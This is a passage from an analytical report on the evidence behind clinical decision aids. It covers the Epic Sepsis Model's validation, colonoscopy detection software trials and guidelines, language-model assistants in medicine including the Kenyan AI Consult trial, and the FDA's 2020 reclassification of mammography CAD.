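Mammography may have been a special case, because few decision aids earn a federal fee of their own and few doctors look for a disease that affects fewer than one in 100 of the people they examine. Hospitals also adopted two later aids before anyone knew whether patients did better. The Epic Sepsis Model, which works from hospital records rather than images, reached hundreds of American hospitals without FDA review and with almost no published testing by outsiders. Software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy does much the same job as CAD, but researchers ran dozens of randomised trials of it.

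### What the Epic Sepsis Model predicts

Sepsis, a severe immune response to infection, affects 1.7 million American adults a year and kills about 270,000, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Prompt treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses. Epic Systems, one of the largest American makers of electronic health records, offers a model that uses these records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis.

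*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a penalised logistic regression. Several times an hour, the model adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

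Two of Epic's design choices later caused problems. Epic used billing codes to define sepsis. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* thought this was imprecise. Epic also included antibiotics in the score. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score may reflect something the doctor knows.

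Hospitals could adopt the model easily because it came with record software they already had and did not need FDA review. Pew counted 170 hospitals and other providers that had adopted it since 2017. Epic also gave financial incentives to health systems that used its algorithms, according to a July 2021 STAT News investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

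### The Michigan test

The University of Michigan's hospital system used the model, and its researchers tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compares the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' outcomes. The table is derived from the paper's figures for alerts at a score of 6 or more.

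| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected a third of the sepsis cases. It produced alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and seven in eight of those patients did not have sepsis. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

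News coverage made one result look worse than it was. The Epic Sepsis Model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could help most. Pew wrote that the model had found only 7% of the patients whom doctors missed, as did Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those that doctors treated promptly, so the model must have found a larger share of the missed ones. Even so, staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find each of the 183.

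Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence. It told Jercich that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. It told Pew that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and ignored two published studies of the model.

The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's own hospital committee had chosen 6, which is within Epic's range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more cases. The objections about tuning and definitions are fairer, since a model built around billing codes will probably look worse against a clinical definition, but hospitals want warning of the illness itself. The result was not limited to Michigan. The systematic review pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an area under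 the curve of 0.65, though results varied widely between hospitals.

### Whether the alerts came before the doctors acted

An alert adds little if the doctor has already noticed the problem. Kamran and colleagues therefore recalculated the original model's accuracy at Michigan with three different cut-off times, using 77,582 hospital stays.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
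|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff first acted as if they suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, staff suspected sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. They counted as suspecting it once they ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. Under the strictest cut-off, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about as accurate as choosing patients at random, since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis.

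The 0.47 may be somewhat too low. Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, which gave them many chances to reach a high score, whereas half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. The drop from 0.87 is still far too large for this alone to explain.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using a weighted sum, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients. Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

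Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions side by side on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. Only the new version sent alerts, while the old one ran in the background.

| Range across the four systems | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
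| Flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The revised version did better at every site. Its area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before staff suspected sepsis were counted, a test the earlier version had failed. When it correctly identified sepsis, it typically did so one to seven hours before staff did.

Most alerts are still false. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. The 60% leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers those scores unreliable. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at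 Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

This study's definition of sepsis requires both a culture and antibiotics, so an alert can turn out to be correct partly because it led a doctor to order them. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends as much on what is counted as on which hospital is chosen. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the revised model an area under the curve of 0.86 when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when every score counts separately. On the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. That measure is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the latest score.

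Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, using the revised model in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Accuracy studies cannot show whether an alert saves lives. Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, compared one hospital before and after it began screening with Epic's score, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward. They call the study hypothesis generating. That seems right, because hospitals often improve several parts of sepsis care at once, and a model that rarely flagged sepsis before doctors did at Michigan is unlikely to explain so large an effect.

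The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a much cruder tool, a checklist called qSOFA. In a randomised trial at five Saudi hospitals, nurses and doctors received an alert whenever a patient had at least two of its three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state). According to NEJM Journal Watch, 45 wards with 60,000 adults introduced the alerts at different times between 2019 and 2021. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on. Staff were trained to respond and had to acknowledge each alert, so some of the benefit may have come from the response routine rather than the accuracy of the checklist.

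Other results mostly agree but are less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of TREWS, a machine-learning alert, in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but clinicians may confirm some kinds of case faster than others. Among the randomised studies in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, one found lower mortality with machine-learning monitoring and another found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

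Sepsis alerts as a group therefore probably save some lives, but Epic's model may not, because the products differ in how early they warn and how often they are wrong.

The FDA cleared a competing sepsis alert, part of Bayesian Health's TREWS, on 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Medical Device Network reported that the company was also seeking an additional Medicare payment for hospitals that use the alert.

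### Counting adenomas instead of cancers

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps. The most important polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The software analyses the live video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Foroutan, Sultan and colleagues call this the most researched use of AI in medicine.

Nearly all of that research uses the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, as a stand-in for patient benefit. There is a good argument for it, because patients of endoscopists with higher rates get fewer bowel cancers afterwards. But that evidence compares doctors, and a doctor who finds many adenomas probably searches carefully and finds the dangerous ones too, whereas software could raise the rate by finding more tiny growths that would never have caused harm.

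*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives pooled results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp that is not precancerous | 28.8% | 34.0% |
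| Adenomas per examination | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Advanced growths, which are large or have other worrying features, are the most likely to become cancer. They make up almost a fifth of the adenomas that endoscopists find unaided, but only about one in 20 of the additional adenomas found with software. This comparison is approximate because the two averages come from different, though overlapping, sets of trials. The increase in patients with an advanced growth was barely statistically significant, and the increase in advanced adenomas per examination was not significant.

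Colonoscopy software finds adenomas that endoscopists overlook. In six trials that measured missed adenomas, it reduced the share missed from 35% to 16%. No randomised trial of CAD showed a similar result.

No trial has measured the software's effect on cancer rates. Researchers have instead simulated ten years for 100,000 people in their sixties. Per 10,000 people in the simulation, 71 developed bowel cancer with the software and 82 without it, and 13 died of it compared with 15. With the software, 635 more people needed follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The uncertainty range for the effect on cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more. The simulation also can't test whether the extra adenomas found by the software lead to fewer cancers, because it takes the link between adenoma detection and cancer from the studies comparing endoscopists. A trial with a good chance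 of detecting a drop from 82 cancers to 71 per 10,000 people would need roughly 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years.

### Three guideline panels in 2025

Three expert panels published guidelines in the spring of 2025, working from largely the same evidence.

- The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation. In AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, it called adenoma detection an important surrogate but rated the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain.
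- The BMJ's panel advised against routine use, as Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, explain. The recommendation is a weak one.
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised in favour, also weakly, by 13 votes to six. Bretthauer and colleagues wrote up the decision.

The panels disagreed mostly about values. Most of the European panel thought a well-informed patient would accept more follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The BMJ panel thought most patients would not, because the benefit was uncertain and the burden likely. The BMJ panel also included three patients and seven methodologists, while the European panel consisted of the society's own members. The BMJ panel considered anyone having a colonoscopy, but the European panel left out people with symptoms.

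Shahnaz Sultan, who led the American panel, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" and would need to find the truly difficult ones. This is consistent with the fall in misses, because a doctor who is looking elsewhere can miss a small polyp that is easy to recognise. But if the growths that matter most are also hard to recognise, that limits how much cancer the software can prevent.

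### Did Polish endoscopists lose skill?

An aid might also change how doctors work when it is off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that began using polyp software in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

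| | Three months before | Three months after, software off | Three months after, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on.

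But the examinations with the software on give a reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. In the pooled trials, software raised the detection rate by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed in Poland, the endoscopists should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with it on, but they found them in 25.3%. Something may have lowered detection in every examination that winter, with or without the software. If so, doctors whose skill was intact would have found adenomas in about 21% of patients without the software, close to the 22.4% they achieved.

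One obvious possible explanation is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the time with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, excluding the first 100 at each centre, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed from those in the first period, or the endoscopists may have hurried. The study had no data on how long each examination took.

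Two other details weaken the case for lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063). The five women endoscopists, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounted for about two thirds of the missing cases. Their rate had started unusually high and might have fallen anyway.

Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If using the software makes doctors worse when they work without it, the unaided groups in the randomised trials may have done worse than ordinary care, which would mean the trials exaggerated the benefit. The Polish data cannot rule this out, but the change in caseload explains them at least as well. A study by Okumura and colleagues also provides evidence against such a decline, and an editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, takes it as a reassuring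 sign that endoscopists learn from the software. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same endoscopists would work both with and without the software.

### How the two cases compare with CAD

| | CAD | Epic Sepsis Model | Colonoscopy software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence at adoption | Company studies, mostly of past films, that the FDA reviewed | Company tests, with no FDA review | Early randomised trials that counted adenomas |
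| Who paid | Medicare and private insurers, for each use | Hospitals, some with incentives from Epic | Unsettled: the AGA lists cost and resource use as gaps in the evidence |
| What the first large studies measured | Radiologists' accuracy in ordinary practice | Accuracy of the alerts | Adenomas found |
| What happened next | Clinics kept using it | Epic revised the model, but many hospitals kept the original | Guideline panels disagreed |

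Hospitals adopted Epic's model even though insurers paid no fee for its use, so early adoption doesn't require a fee like the one insurers paid for CAD. Such a fee may matter less when the software comes with a system the hospital already owns. Buyers of both products had evidence about accuracy but almost none about patient outcomes, even though CAD had gone through the FDA's most demanding review and Epic's model had gone through no FDA review.

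Mammography was more unusual in how long its problem stayed hidden. A large independent test of Epic's sepsis model appeared about three years after its release, compared with nine for CAD, and Epic replaced the model the following year. Sepsis is common in hospitals. Michigan alone had 2,552 cases in under a year, whereas the CAD group in the 2007 registry study included only 156 women with cancer.

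The evidence is more favourable for colonoscopy software than for CAD, because trials consistently show that doctors find more growths with it. It is less clear whether the additional growths matter, which is also the main doubt about the additional cancers found in the Swedish mammography trial. That trial at least counted interval cancers, but the colonoscopy trials did not count the equivalent, which would be cancers diagnosed in the years after a clear colonoscopy.

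## Language-model assistants in health care, 2022 to 2026

A language-model assistant is a chatbot or similar tool built on a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. CAD, sepsis alerts and polyp software each look for one thing, but the same language model can summarise a consultation, suggest a diagnosis or explain a prescription. ChatGPT made such models available to anyone with a web browser in late 2022. The best systems now diagnose simulated cases far better than individual doctors do. Working with a model has improved doctors' performance by much less than that, and in a Kenyan trial of more than 9,000 patients, patient outcomes were not measurably better.

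### The main kinds, and who pays

- Note-writing tools, often called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the note.
- Question-answering tools reply to a clinician who types in a case or a query.
- Plan-checking tools read the record as the clinician fills it in and comment on the diagnosis and treatment.
- Patient chatbots answer people directly, often with no professional involved.

Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as rapid in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, but their figures measure research rather than use. They count about 6,000 publications on AI in health care in 2021 and more than 27,900 in 2025. Most of them work for Google, which makes such models. Some doctors began using general chatbots early. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with GPT-4, 22 of the 92 physicians already used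 GPT at least weekly, though doctors who volunteer for such a trial are probably more interested in the technology than most.

Price is hardly an obstacle to adoption. AI Consult, a plan-checking tool at a private clinic chain in Kenya, costs four US cents per patient in model fees, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, gave the chain computing credits to help develop the tool. CAD's spread depended heavily on Medicare's fee, but a clinic can pay four cents per patient without asking an insurer, so payers may never have an opportunity to demand evidence.

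### Simulated cases

The most striking test came from Microsoft, which published it in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations. In each one, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to give a diagnosis.

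A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case lacks a test result, the gatekeeper generates a plausible fictional one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of its replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

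Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. For example, one role keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, and another argues against the leading one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

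The emergency result is more relevant to ordinary care than Microsoft's result on the journal's hard cases. A generalist facing one of those cases would normally call in specialists, but Microsoft compared its system only with doctors working individually. The cases also include no healthy people, so a system that readily suspects rare diseases could do well on them but order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic. Microsoft partly addressed this by estimating the price of every test. A cheaper configuration still scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

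Tests on real records have given similar results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an April study, also in Science, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on records of patients the emergency department had already treated. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* notes that the model worked from text alone, whereas doctors also use images, sounds and the patient's appearance. David Reich of Mount Sinai Health System, who was not involved in the study, called the technology "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time".

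Both studies tested software alone. CAD also did well in such tests, but most of its correct prompts marked cancers that radiologists would have found anyway. If a system is right on 80% of cases and doctors are right on 47%, then the system is right and the doctors are wrong on at least 33% of all cases. Such a system could therefore help a doctor far more than CAD could, provided that the doctor can tell when to accept its answer.

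### Doctors working with a model

In the first well-known experiment, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' performance. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases using ordinary reference tools, with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

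The 92 physicians in the later GPT-4 trial chose what to do for patients in five cases, and experts agreed in advance on how to score the answers. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the model did improve scores, by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and that physicians using it spent about two more minutes per case. Some of the gain may come from the extra time, since a doctor who thinks for longer is likely to mention more of the items on a scoring list.

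Researchers have since tried to improve how doctors and models work together. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a version of GPT-4 customised to work through a case with the clinician, because doctors using the ordinary version had done worse than the model alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a model that made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still gathering information, and found signs of overreliance. The timing resembles reading a mammogram with the prompts already showing. The paper says that training doctors to use AI and building it into a joint routine may both produce larger gains.

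*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Forty-six physicians who assess skin conditions made 736 paired decisions, and their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were incorrect. Both findings in the title can be true at once. Suppose a model is right on 86 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is right on 60 of those 86 and seven of the other 14. If the doctor using the model is right on 75 of the 86 and three of the 14, the doctor's total rises from 67 to 78, but four patients get a wrong answer because the doctor trusted the software. An average gain can hide such errors, just as an average effect of zero could with CAD.

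A comparison group without AI is also increasingly unlike ordinary practice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes a randomised study from April 2026 in which each physician handled two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical chatbots. The unrestricted cases most closely resemble how a doctor with a phone now works.

Experiments like these can be small because their outcome is a score. For its trial, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that 35 doctors per group would be enough to detect a 16-point difference. Detecting a difference in patient outcomes takes thousands of patients.

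### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. Its first assistant, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. The later version of AI Consult sends the record, with the patient's identity removed, to OpenAI's GPT-4o as the officer types. The officer then sees a green light for no issues, yellow for minor ones or red for serious concerns, and can ignore any of them.

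*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Fewer errors should benefit patients, but many people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover even if the clinical officer makes an error.

Agweyu and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial that followed the patients. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with AI Consult and 51 without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death.

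| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Antibiotic spending per patient | $3.71 | $3.85 |

The raw count of failures was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably reversed because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

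A tool that reduces treatment failures can appear to increase them if it is used more often where failures are common. In an invented example, treatment without the tool fails for 4% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both. Officers with the tool see 1,100 patients at A and 400 at B, while officers without it see 400 at A and 1,100 at B. The group with the tool has 36 failures among 1,500 patients, and the group without it has 27 among the same number.

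The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, and it was the planned analysis. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the average, which makes agreement among them more likely.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. On similar assumptions, a trial would need roughly 35,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, and more than 100,000 to detect a change in deaths and hospital admissions. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

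The software's advice was usually good, but the officers often did not follow it. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified. Radiologists had been right to dismiss nearly all of CAD's prompts, but here the main problem was that officers relied on the software too little. The officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

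The panel reviewed only red alerts, so it did not measure how often a green light was wrong. A green light is equivalent to a mammogram on which CAD placed no prompts, and CAD seems to have done the most harm in those cases.

The officers' notes also improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and ratings for treatment plans and overall completeness improved about as much. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which would improve the note even if the care stayed the same. Antibiotic prescribing and the detection of high blood pressure did not clearly change, which suggests that care changed less than the notes did.

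Fourteen days is also too short to capture some benefits. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. Such a defect might cause no trouble for months, so the trial could easily have counted the visit as a success even if she had missed it. One story cannot show how common such cases are. The trial also left out patients who needed emergency stabilisation. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

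### Tools that write notes

AI scribes are meant to save clinicians time and effort, and researchers have mostly measured those two things. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews 13 studies, including two randomised trials. In one of the trials, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, scores fell by 40 points with DAX Copilot and 32 with Nabla.

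The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and the scale measures how they felt, so some of the improvement may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool. The same caution applies more strongly to *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which surveyed 263 clinicians in six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%.

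Time savings from AI scribes look much larger in simulations than in clinics. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 36.3% of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one. The review's pooled estimate for time saved is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and its confidence interval ranges from a large saving to a moderate loss.

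Patients care whether the doctor listens and whether the note is right. Clinicians in the six-system study said they could give patients more of their attention, which is encouraging, but nobody surveyed the patients. Omitting an allergy from a note could matter far more to a patient than saving the doctor a minute. The doctor is supposed to catch such errors by reading the draft. But checking hundreds of fluent, mostly accurate notes resembles checking thousands of mostly false prompts, because in both tasks the rare item that matters looks much like the rest.

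### Patients on their own

High scores in simulations are weak evidence of how well a chatbot will help someone at home. The gatekeeper in Nori and colleagues' simulation answers accurately and in clinical language whenever it is asked the right question. A worried parent may leave out the symptom that matters, misunderstand a question or stop reading before the warning.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that a chatbot used to check symptoms may fail to point out signs that need urgent care, or may alarm someone who is well. A study could count both errors by recording where people decide to seek care and whether they needed it. Checking only whether the chatbot named the right disease would miss people who got the right answer and still stayed at home.

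Randomised trials with patients have begun, and Agweyu and colleagues cite two from 2026. One is of a chatbot intended to ease the move from primary care to a specialist, and the other is of a primary-care chatbot designed with the community that would use it. A good result in either would apply to a purpose-built tool in a planned setting, but many people consult a general chatbot that nobody has adapted to their clinic or country.

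### How far the comparison with CAD holds

The main lesson of CAD, that accurate software can leave patients no better off, applies even more to tools that do many jobs. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that a general model may have hundreds or thousands of tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. They also cite a review of more than 760 evaluations, which found that too much attention went to accuracy and too little to safety and usefulness. Even choosing an outcome to measure is difficult. The outcome used at Penda, treatment failure, had to cover everything from skin complaints to malaria, and Agweyu and colleagues consider the right measure an open question.

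Frequent updates weaken the lesson somewhat. Language models have improved, whereas defenders of CAD had no evidence from practice that newer versions were better. The Kenyan trial tested a 2025 release of GPT-4o, so its result is a poor guide to what a 2026 model could achieve. However, officers would not necessarily follow good advice from a newer model, and each update makes it harder to know which version a clinic's evidence applies to.

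Open-ended output could weaken the lesson or strengthen it, but on present evidence it strengthens it. Unlike a CAD prompt, which gave no reasons, an assistant can explain its answer and cite sources, which gives a doctor something to check. Explanations and citations can also make a mistake more convincing, and the study of skin specialists and other physicians found false reliance even though the model showed its citations.

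Outcome evidence matters even more for treatment plans, because they have no single right answer. Follow-up eventually shows whether most women had cancer, so researchers could at least agree on CAD's accuracy. Each case in Nori and colleagues' simulations also had a known diagnosis, and the grading model disagreed with physicians on only five of the 112 answers they checked. Experts score a treatment plan, by contrast, against a list they drew up themselves, and a plan can score well without helping the patient.

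CAD's flat results are a poor forecast for chatbots used outside clinics, because someone at home with no doctor has much more to gain than a skilled radiologist did. But a chatbot's mistakes reach the patient directly, with no radiologist to check them first, so measuring harm is more important than it was for CAD.

### The case for moving quickly

There is a good case for adopting these assistants in Kenya before outcome evidence exists. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system, so better access to clinics would not be enough. A tool that improves the decisions of a clinical officer with nobody senior to ask could therefore save many lives.

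AI Consult's model fees were four cents per patient, or $8 for each treatment failure prevented if the tool prevents five per 1,000 patients. Antibiotic spending also fell by about 15 cents per patient after adjustment, more than the model fees, but that analysis was not planned in advance and leaves out the cost of running the record system. A clinic manager who has to choose today can reasonably prefer a cheap tool that probably helps a little, even if the result is not statistically significant. The main reservation is that a trial of this size could not rule out rare harm.

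Large capability gains strengthen the argument against waiting for outcome evidence. Nobody claimed that CAD could read a mammogram better than a radiologist, but MAI-DxO diagnosed emergency cases much better than physicians did. If even a third of that advantage carried over to real patients, a delay of several years would lead to many avoidable mistakes. The argument is weaker where patients can already see a doctor promptly, and for note-writing tools, which mainly benefit staff.

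Clinics that adopt a tool quickly can still run a trial of it. Penda's clinics enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks, during ordinary visits, switching the tool on for some officers and off for others.

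## How much evidence to require before sale

In January 2020, less than five years after Lehman and colleagues found no benefit from CAD in 625,625 digital mammograms, the FDA made mammography CAD easier to sell. Its order, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), moved the software from class III, which requires premarket approval, to class II, where 510(k) clearance is enough. The order took effect on 21 February and also covered software that marks breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays and decay on dental X-rays.

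The lighter route requires evidence that radiologists read better with the software, which the FDA had not demanded of MammoReader. Neither route requires evidence that patients do better. How much that matters depends on how likely a new tool is to work and how soon doctors would stop using one that doesn't.

### What replaced approval

Class II devices of this kind must meet "special controls", which are requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. For CAD, the manufacturer must describe the algorithm and its limitations and report tests showing that the software "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The test set needs enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate performance in each. The label must describe the order of reading, the training users need and the situations in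 which the software may fail.

Companies usually show the improvement with a reader study, but some products can avoid one. When the FDA proposed the change in the Federal Register (2018), it explained that if a new product had the same purpose as one already on sale but used different technology, comparing the two on the same images could be enough. Suppose product A won approval in 2002 by marking cancers on old films, product B marks as many of them as A, and product C marks as many as B. All three could be on sale even though nobody has tested whether any of them helps radiologists.

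### The FDA's reasons

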